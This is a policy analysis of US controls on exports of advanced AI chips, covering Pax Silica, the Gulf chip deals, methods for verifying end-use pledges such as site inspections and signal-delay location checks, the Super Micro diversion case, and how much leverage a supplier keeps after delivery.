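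India joined Pax Silica early in 2026, sooner than Bhandari had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026). The EU followed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* also lists the UAE, Qatar, Germany and the Netherlands, with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the newest members. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but did not sign the declaration.

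The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding but commits signatories to coordinate export controls, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member as US Locks In AI Supply-Chain* (2026). It has no common control list, no threshold for chips and no rule against selling what a partner has refused to sell. COCOM had a shared embargo list, and even the Wassenaar Arrangement has a control list and regular reports between members.

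Washington has not treated Pax Silica members alike either. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected members to get advanced chips and relief from some export controls. Less than a year later, Singapore, one of the first signatories, was on the list of five countries that present a diversion risk.

The November rule disadvantages some chip designers in Israel, another first signatory. Chip factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS regards the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that designers based outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot become authorized, which shuts out Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved. A:1 lists Wassenaar members, so this is one of the few provisions in the chip rules that still benefit members of a multilateral regime. The UAE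 is in A:5, so an Emirati designer appears to have a route to authorization that an Israeli one lacks.

### How the designs compare

A common rule with published upgrades seems best in theory for protecting shared controls, because every government can see what it must do and what it will get. However, the United States abandoned this design before companies had to comply with it.

The Gulf record does not support the common view that separate deals are fast. The UAE framework dates from May 2025, but G42 was not approved until November 2025, and a first delivery was not confirmed until May 2026. By contrast, the November 2026 rule took effect within days of its release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment.

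A common rule takes longer when officials disagree about it. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) interprets the statement as a sign that agencies were split over issuing the rule at all. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months, but signing required little of its members.

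Equal treatment depends largely on whether a country can meet the criteria by its own efforts. Poland had no clear way into the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, though it could have doubled its cap by giving assurances that any middle-tier government could give. Malaysia can improve its export controls and its cooperation with BIS, the two things BIS says it will consider, but it could not easily match the UAE's wartime help or investment pledges. Under all of these designs, however, Washington alone judges whether a country has done enough.

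A supplier has the most leverage over a buyer when it bargains with that buyer separately, since it can ask for whatever the buyer has to offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could gain at most another 50,000 H100s by giving assurances, so one that wanted ten times as many had little reason to make major concessions. But uniform terms also protect the supplier, because no government can point to a neighbour's better deal.

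The designs also affect each other. Steptoe observed in 2025 that Washington could create leverage for deals by first tightening the general licence requirements, and the five newly restricted countries now have a reason to seek deals of their own. The Vanguard USA reports that shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If BIS eases its requirement for countries that take steps like this, the requirement will have improved controls outside the United States. If BIS eases it in return for investment, other governments will conclude that they can gain access by offering investment.

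A club might give Washington less leverage. Steptoe expected small groups of like-minded states to weaken its position in bilateral trade talks. That would help the other members, and it may be one reason Pax Silica has no export rules so far.

The Diffusion Rule would have burdened BIS heavily by requiring it to track running totals for well over 100 countries and vet data centres one by one. The November rule moves much of the work to companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) advises data centres, even in allied countries, to screen their customers' owners and track how much computing power each group of customers uses. It suggests that lenders add export controls to their checks before financing a project. Separate deals reduce the number of licences needed, by about 50 a year in the UAE's case. But officials have to monitor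 each deal's terms and exporters have to learn them, which is manageable for two Gulf states but would be much harder for thirty countries.

Washington can reverse any of these designs without a vote in Congress. The Diffusion Rule set out a three-year schedule so that companies could plan, but the government dropped it after four months. The November rule is open to comment until 19 January 2027. A court could also narrow it, given BIS's earlier advice that remote computing was outside its regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the bill to give it authority over remote computing.

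A deal is harder to drop than a general rule, because the partner has made pledges in return and can retaliate. The buyer gets a firmer promise, but the supplier has less room to change the terms as chips and models improve. The drawback of an easily reversed rule is that a government that expects the terms to change with the next administration has less reason to pass export control laws, or open its data centres to inspectors, to meet them.

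## Checking that an end-use pledge is kept

When a Gulf company pledges to keep American chips in Abu Dhabi and use them only for approved customers and civilian work, whoever checks the pledge has to find out where the chips are, who uses them and what for. Evidence that the company kept one part of the pledge is weak evidence that it kept the others. The chips can all be in their racks while a barred company rents them over a network, and an approved customer can use them for work that the deal forbids.

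*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts ten methods by these three questions, covering only those that could be working within about a year. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer linked to a state would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" that a moderately resourced one could. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not tests. They assessed costs the same way, with few figures.

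| Question | Method | Rating | Who does the work | Cost or burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Software could do much of the reading |
| Where? | Site visits | High | BIS or auditor | Highest in staff and travel, and invasive |
| Where? | Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | BIS or auditor | Cheaper than visits, intrusive mainly at installation |
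| Where? | Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Medium | BIS or auditor, with the site's staff | Cheaper than visits, no cameras to install |
| Where? | Random return of chips | High | BIS or auditor picks the chips, the owner ships them | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |
| Where? | Location by signal delay | High | Chipmaker builds it, exporters or users run it | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
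| Who? | Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Exporter, auditor or screening service | Heavy if done by hand |
| Who? | Audits of those checks | Medium | Auditor and BIS | Reports on every large customer |
| For what? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Auditor | Small, because it relies largely on public records |
| For what? | Audits of computing sold | Medium | Cloud company reports, BIS or auditor reviews | Access to logs and bills |

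BIS would need to accredit the auditors in the table, but it has no system for doing so. For now, BIS and the companies that sell the chips are responsible for checking that pledges are kept.

### Finding the chips

A document check traces a random sample of chips through the licence, invoice, air waybill and destination warehouse log. The trail is often long because, although Nvidia sells some chips directly, it sells others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is also liable, but American officials may need its government's help to see its books, and documents can be false. The method works best for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to barred customers.

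The documents also list the chips that should be at a site. Every other check depends on this list, because an inspector can't otherwise tell that a chip is missing. BIS's own records are a weak substitute, because licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. New shipments to approved recipients in the UAE now produce only the export filings.

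On a site visit, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the records, photograph the equipment and look for signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports because of the cost. Video is cheaper, and fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, with each camera in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. The IAEA monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while a remote auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These precautions matter more now that AI can generate convincing live video.

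Under random return, BIS checks a chip without visiting the site. It picks the chip by serial number and gives the owner a day or two to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip is secretly in another country will struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption would be small for older chips, which data centres already replace when they fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Returning one of the GB300s that Gulf companies are buying could be more disruptive, because Nvidia sells them mainly in racks of 72 linked chips.

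### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to examine all 35,000 chips in an order like G42's. If a share p of the chips is missing and an inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 random checks will find at least one missing chip with 95 percent probability, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. If 0.5 percent are missing, it takes 598 checks. These numbers hardly change with the size of the fleet, so inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips at a large site. But a given number of missing chips is harder to detect in a larger fleet, because it is a smaller share of the total. A loss of 1,750 chips is 5 percent of 35,000 but only 0.5 percent of 350,000.

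If an inspector checks a fixed share of the fleet, the chance of catching a given number of tampered devices doesn't depend on the fleet's size. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to devices leaving a factory. If 1,000 devices have been tampered with, testing one device in every thousand gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Testing three in every thousand raises the chance to 95 percent.

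The right number of checks depends on how large a loss would matter. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount a first bomb might need. No equivalent has been published for any chip deal. The closest in American rules is the limit of 12 million TPP on computing power for companies from embargoed countries, which equals about 200 GB300s, or just under 0.6 percent of an order of 35,000. By that BIS standard, an inspector in Abu Dhabi should plan more than 500 checks rather than 59.

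The formula assumes that the inspector notices every missing chip. Suppose the operator replaces each missing chip with a replica that passes inspection half the time. With 5 percent of the chips missing, the inspector now needs 119 checks instead of 59. If replicas always pass, no number of checks is enough. The operator must also not know in advance which racks the inspector will pick.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

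Advanced AI chips carry a secret cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with its key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The greatest possible distance is therefore

distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2).

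A 5-millisecond round trip between the server and the chip means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, the chip can't be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, a round trip of at least 20 milliseconds. The chip could still be in Iran, which is just across the Gulf and also under an American arms embargo.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect a slow connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, illustrates this with a server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.7 milliseconds one way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Tokyo and almost certainly not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.2 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Shanghai, including Japan. Internet routes are so indirect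 that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times further away. The sensible rule is to treat a chip that cannot answer fast enough as unverified and inspect it in person.

An owner gains nothing by adding delay under such a rule. A private fibre line that avoids the internet's detours would mislead a system calibrated to ordinary internet speeds, but it still could not carry signals faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond. Theft of the chip's key is a more basic threat, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access, which a chip's owner always has, might extract the key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and matched chips with up to 100 percent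 accuracy in small tests.

IAPS expected that motivated and sophisticated buyers could get around location checks, but valued the checks as a deterrent to everyone else. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper's "high" rating, which is supposed to hold against state-linked buyers. A medium rating seems safer until someone has tested the method against a determined opponent. Location checks would at least be cheap. IAPS thought several dozen servers would cover the world and estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million for several years. The later estimate is higher, but still tiny compared with the price of the chips.

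The method also cannot check a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip cannot respond. So it detects diversion in transit only when the chip fails to appear where it was due.

### Knowing the customer

Exporters already collect basic facts about buyers, such as name, address and financial statements. In an enhanced check, they would also establish who ultimately owns the buyer, who runs it and where the chips will go, and would screen all those names against the Entity List and other American lists. Commercial services can trace ownership through corporate filings in many countries, but they depend on those filings being accurate, so a front company whose filings look legitimate may pass.

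These checks happen before a sale, so they cannot show whether the buyer later changes hands. BIS could still audit whether the exporter did them honestly by matching customer reports against licences and shipments and looking for large buyers with no report. BIS guidance warns exporters against "self-blinding", such as discouraging customers from talking about their plans.

Exporters don't deal directly with the customers who rent computing power. Nvidia or a server builder knows it is selling to G42, but only G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, knows who logs in. The November 2026 rule makes exporters ask how a data centre screens its customers, so the quality of the answer depends on a company that earns money from those customers.

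### Why use is harder to check than place

The same chip can train a medical model or a military one with no change to the hardware. Inspectors can sample the traces left by a centrifuge plant that makes weapons-grade uranium, but a chip that has finished a job looks like any other chip. Remote use involves no shipment, so inspectors have no customs record or serial number to trace. Some of the most worrying work, such as research on biological weapons, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so a barred user may already have enough at home.

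The simplest check is to compare a customer's stated use with its line of business. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should be asked why it needs them. This check is rated low because anyone willing to set up a plausible AI company can pass it.

An audit of computing sold is more exact. The cloud company takes its logs and bills and calculates, for each customer,

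operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40 percent of that peak, the total is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 700, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Utilisation is the least certain of these figures. If the auditor has to guess it, 30 to 50 percent is a reasonable range, which gives a total between 5.4 × 10²³ and 9.0 × 10²³.

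The November 2026 rule instead limits the computing power available to such customers at one time, regardless of how long they use it. An auditor applying that limit would find nothing wrong with 700 H100s at one site, even if the customer had rented the same number from each of several other companies. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

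Neither figure shows what the customer did with the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Its performance against deliberate disguise is largely unknown. Even at 95 percent accuracy, most alarms can be false if few customers are cheating. If 10 of 1,000 customers were secretly training models, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about guilty and innocent customers alike, it would flag nine or ten of the guilty and about 50 of the innocent, so five in every six alarms would be false. The software also cannot distinguish training of a permitted model from training of a forbidden one.

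More ambitious methods are mostly still proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which the operator logs every job and a verifier re-runs a sample of them to check the log. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the chips' working hours, too little time is left for a secret project. The verifier has to re-run the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which the report calls "a tall order". Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an operator could not rewrite its records unnoticed before an audit. Meters on the chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four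 years to get them into wide use.

A supplier signing a deal today can therefore get decent evidence of who the large customers are and how much computing they buy, but it mostly has to trust the operator to keep a promise such as "no military use".

### Staged servers and an overstretched agency

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". According to the indictment, when a Commerce Department officer came in December 2025 to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage, the real ones had already gone to China and the defendants had replaced them with non-working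 replicas bearing copied labels. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

That man, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

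If the allegations are right, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people who meet them, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a server on and verify its chips' identities using their keys. The case also exposes a weakness in location software, because nobody expects a signal from a server in storage. A deal that relies on such software needs to limit how long chips may stay switched off before someone has to see them running.

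Other checks fail because companies forge papers, hide owners behind intermediaries or avoid asking questions whose answers would lose them a sale. Catching this takes investigators, and BIS has too few resources to do it. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but that has to cover all of BIS's work, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect it to close the gap.

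Chips sold under big bilateral deals are easier to inspect in one respect, because many of them sit in a few known buildings. If a two-person team could check 100 chips a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, 598 checks at one site would take six days. Inspecting ten such sites four times a year would take the team about 240 working days. Checking the same number of chips spread across hundreds of small buyers and resellers in dozens of countries would take far more people. The Gulf campuses are therefore where BIS could most easily inspect, if it had the right to.

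Insiders could also help BIS by reporting violations. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and require BIS to start investigating credible reports within 60 days (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill would also bar employers from retaliating, but an engineer in Abu Dhabi could not count on that protection, because American law is hard to enforce against a local employer and does not bind the local police.

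### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia built location software in 2025 as part of a tool for managing large fleets of chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that the software would be optional for customers and would come first to Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Nvidia now calls the tool Fleet Intelligence. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has published the code of the part that customers install so they can see what data leaves their machines.

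On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* links the change to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under American investigation over possible diversion of chips to China.

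The tool so far covers more than 100,000 chips, about a fifth of what the UAE alone could reportedly import in a year under its framework. Core42 looks like a neocloud and would presumably have to use the tool, but a Gulf ministry that buys chips for itself would not. The requirement is also Nvidia's own policy, and Nvidia profits from the customers it checks. It could relax the policy once attention moves elsewhere, unless Congress makes something like it law.

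The Chip Security Act would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could comply, though they put nothing in writing (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026; roughly, "Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track its").

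By early December 2026 the act was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers must still pass the bill, as they have done every year for decades.

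The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring the inventory. How well this works would depend largely on which methods the department accepts. Infobae reports that the text allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. Sworn statements would add little, since a company willing to divert chips would presumably also sign a false one. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest.

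The act would help officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm that it has a valid licence before going online. That would give the supplier continuing leverage over the buyer, much as supplying fuel for a reactor does, and buyers would resist it for that reason. Calls in Washington for location checks have already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about hidden controls in its chips. Nvidia denies that there are any.

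### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited the sites that Iraq had declared and accounted for the nuclear material there, as their agreement required. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad that the inspectors regularly visited. Avellar and Grunewald partly attribute the failure to the agency's heavy reliance on mechanical, facility-by-facility inspection. The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had few means of finding out whether it was complete.

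The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The IAEA then began wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared enrichment, and the Additional Protocol gave its inspectors access to more places. The agency also moved to what it calls a state-level approach, in which it plans inspections using everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities instead of treating each facility separately.

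An audit that only checked that G42's listed chips were in their racks would not reveal chips the company had bought through a reseller, or Chinese chips it had freed for other work by moving approved customers onto American ones. Electricity use gives a rough test of whether the list is complete. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips should draw about 70 megawatts, so a site that steadily draws 100 megawatts is also running something else. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, though neither method shows what the machines are doing.

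Chip inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because nobody in the Gulf can make a GB300, whereas Iraq could build its own equipment to enrich uranium. Nearly all such chips come from one designer and one manufacturer, so inspectors can count them at the source and track them from there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this approach over searching for hidden data centres. It works only for American-designed chips, and becomes less useful as Chinese chips improve.

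### What a deal has to grant

American officials have no right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh unless the recipient government allows it. Any check beyond the documents and the software on the chips therefore requires access to be negotiated in the deal.

Checking a pledge starts with a list of every chip by serial number and site, updated whenever a chip moves, fails or goes into storage. BIS already gets part of this information in the monthly reports on chips for American-owned companies in Malaysia and Singapore, so the US government currently asks for more regular information about a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia than about G42's in Abu Dhabi.

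Inspectors need access at short notice to the racks they choose, with permission to switch servers on. If the deal relies on location software, it should specify the longest response time that counts as proof of location and how long an owner has to explain why a chip has stopped responding. In return, the recipient can reasonably ask for assurances, such as a promise that the software will report only approximate locations. Checks based on response delay are compatible with that promise because they can show only roughly where a chip is, and they don't reveal what it is computing.

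Customer records will be harder to get. Core42 sells computing to foreign governments partly by promising to keep their business private from outsiders, so a deal has to specify whether that promise or the American audit takes priority. One compromise is an independent auditor who sees the names, ownership and computing power of all large customers but reports only violations. The deal would also have to lift any local secrecy rules that block the audit. Because Iraq's declared sites were the wrong place to look, inspectors also need some right to ask about undeclared sites. They need access to customs and company records, and people who come forward need protection.

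Detecting a problem achieves little unless it has consequences. If a chip doesn't come back in time or the recipient refuses a visit, the next shipment should automatically be held until the recipient explains why. Otherwise an official has to choose between overlooking the problem and offending an ally that has promised to invest over $1 trillion. G42's voluntary tracking system shows that a recipient may accept more openness than the rules require.

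BIS, unlike the IAEA, reports the results of its checks to its own government. If Japan or the Netherlands is to keep refusing its own sales because it believes that American chips in the Gulf are secure, it needs to see the evidence, and the deal has to let BIS share it.

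## Weighing the strategic gains and costs of a deal

A deal whose pledges are hard to check can still be worth making if it brings the supplier enough in return. Defenders of the Gulf deals say that partners who build on American chips will not build on Chinese ones, that the deals bring investment to the United States, and that access to the chips rewards governments that support the United States in war. The gain from keeping out Chinese chips depends on how many China could have sold in place of the American ones. Investment and wartime support count as gains only if the deals produced them.

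### The case for selling

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the Gulf sales would "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors caught up. Matthew Eitel, who quotes him in an article for CEPA, writes that Sacks also expected American cloud companies to own and run most of the computing power. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that chip designers need worldwide sales to pay for their next products, so caps on exports to partner countries cost American firms revenue and leave openings for Chinese ones.

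Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has compared the contest over AI exports to Huawei's exports of 5G phone networks. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* questions the comparison, because buyers of American chips do not have to use American models. Alibaba's Qwen became the world's most popular family of open models. Many of its users are Western companies running it on American chips, and an Emirati customer could do the same.

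Sacks's argument has firmer support in the software used to program the chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Foreign customers would help Huawei find and fix such problems, and selling American chips to the Gulf denies Huawei some of those customers.

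Scarcity complicates the investment argument. Senate Democrats objected that the sales would deprive American developers of chips they needed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. G42's first approval, for 35,000, is about 0.6 percent of that, which American buyers would hardly notice. The 500,000 a year reported for the UAE would be more than 8 percent. In the longer term, Eitel worries that the Gulf states will gain leverage over American companies if those companies cannot get enough power at home and come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models.

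BIS tied the July 2026 upgrade to Emirati support in the war with Iran. According to Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Emirati ambassador cited steadfast cooperation under six American presidents (Al Otaiba, 2026).

The prospect of chips probably did not prompt this support. Emirati officials first lobbied against the war, and changed course after Iran's drones hit their country hard. The reward might still encourage other governments to help in a future conflict. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that being a great partner on Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure.

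### Could the Gulf buy Chinese chips instead?

In 2025 ITIF cited analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newer flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's arithmetic performance. Nvidia's B300, the generation G42 is buying, is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at the low-precision number formats used to run models.

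The gap in value for money is smaller. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for a B300, which gives the American chip 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answers, so a Gulf ministry that only wants to run existing models would lose less by buying Chinese chips than one that wants to train its own. If Epoch AI's price for the Ascend predates the 60 percent increase reported in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, the Ascend now compares less well on both measures.

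Quantity is the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is under 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, that Huawei's output will be 1 to 2 percent of American output.

The Emirati orders are large by comparison. G42's first 35,000 chips equal about 130,000 H100s, or 15 percent of what Huawei will make this year. The reported 500,000 chips a year would equal about 1.9 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output. No Gulf government could replace a supply of that size with Chinese chips in 2026, even if Huawei sold nothing at home.

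Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan for full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sends limited volumes of its AI chips to a few countries where demand is strong. Xu also expects many Chinese developers to start training models on the Ascend 950 next year (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, roughly "Huawei says demand for AI chips exceeds supply"), which would leave even fewer chips for export.

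Smaller buyers have a real alternative in Huawei. Malaysia is leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a state AI project worth about $494 million (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*), though it had signed nothing by September. If Malaysia spent the whole sum on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000. Huawei has also considered deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*), and on 30 November it opened an Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*). Renting out chips lets Huawei win foreign customers without shipping hardware, but the chips still come from the same short supply.

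Malaysia's case counts against the claim that American sales keep Chinese chips out. In September 2026 Malaysian buyers could still get Nvidia chips without an American licence, because BIS did not restrict the country until November. The government considered Huawei chips anyway, despite an American warning that using Huawei's 910C anywhere could break US rules. It may have wanted a second supplier in case Washington later restricted sales.

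Research institutes disagree about what China's weakness in chipmaking implies for export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to build better ones. That argument about China applies poorly to the Gulf, where refusing to sell chips would give Huawei some extra customers but would not create a rival chip industry.

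Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips matter this much. DeepSeek released competitive models despite its limited computing power, partly by using memory more efficiently. If better algorithms keep reducing the need for chips, a supplier gives away less by selling them and gains less influence. For now, Huawei's unmet demand and rising prices suggest that Chinese companies still badly want more computing power.

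A buyer can therefore credibly threaten to "buy Chinese" for a modest national project, but the threat is weak for a Gulf-sized campus. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, it estimates that Huawei's 2030 output will be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely 2028 output. Washington had time to ask for stricter terms in 2026, and will probably still have time when the next large buyer comes forward.

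### How much leverage survives delivery

The supplier can withhold everything in the deal before delivery, but afterwards it can withhold only future chips, software updates, repairs and licences. How much this harms the buyer depends on how quickly chips age and how old the buyer's chips already are.

Suppose that a chip loses a quarter of its original value each year, so that it is worth nothing after four, and that a partner has bought the same number every year. Just after a delivery, its four yearly batches are worth

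1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5

times the price of a new batch. If supply stops, a year later they are worth 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5, and after two years 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The halt has removed 40 percent of the value after one year and 70 percent after two.

Most of this loss is relative to newer chips, because an old chip still calculates as fast as it did when new. At the American supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of chips a year, two years without replacements would reduce capacity by less than 1 percent. The table compares several assumptions.

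| Assumption about the partner's chips | Lost after one year | Lost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The partner runs every chip until it fails, at 0.45 percent a year | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Equal purchases each year, each chip retired after four years | 25% | 50% |
| Equal purchases each year, each chip losing a quarter of its original value a year | 40% | 70% |
| One large delivery, each chip losing a quarter of its original value a year | 25% | 50% |
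| Purchases that double each year, each chip retired after four years | 7% | 20% |

A Gulf state that is building fast resembles the last row. Most of its chips are new, so a halt would shrink its current fleet only slightly but leave it far short of the fleet it had planned. If its purchases had kept doubling each year, so would its fleet. With a halt, the fleet is 53 percent smaller than planned after one year and 80 percent smaller after two.

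The threat of a halt therefore works best on a government that wants to stay near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's yearly output could grow from the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, so a fleet that stopped growing would soon be small by comparison. The threat has less effect on a government that already has enough chips for its purposes, such as running a surveillance system or a military model it has already trained.

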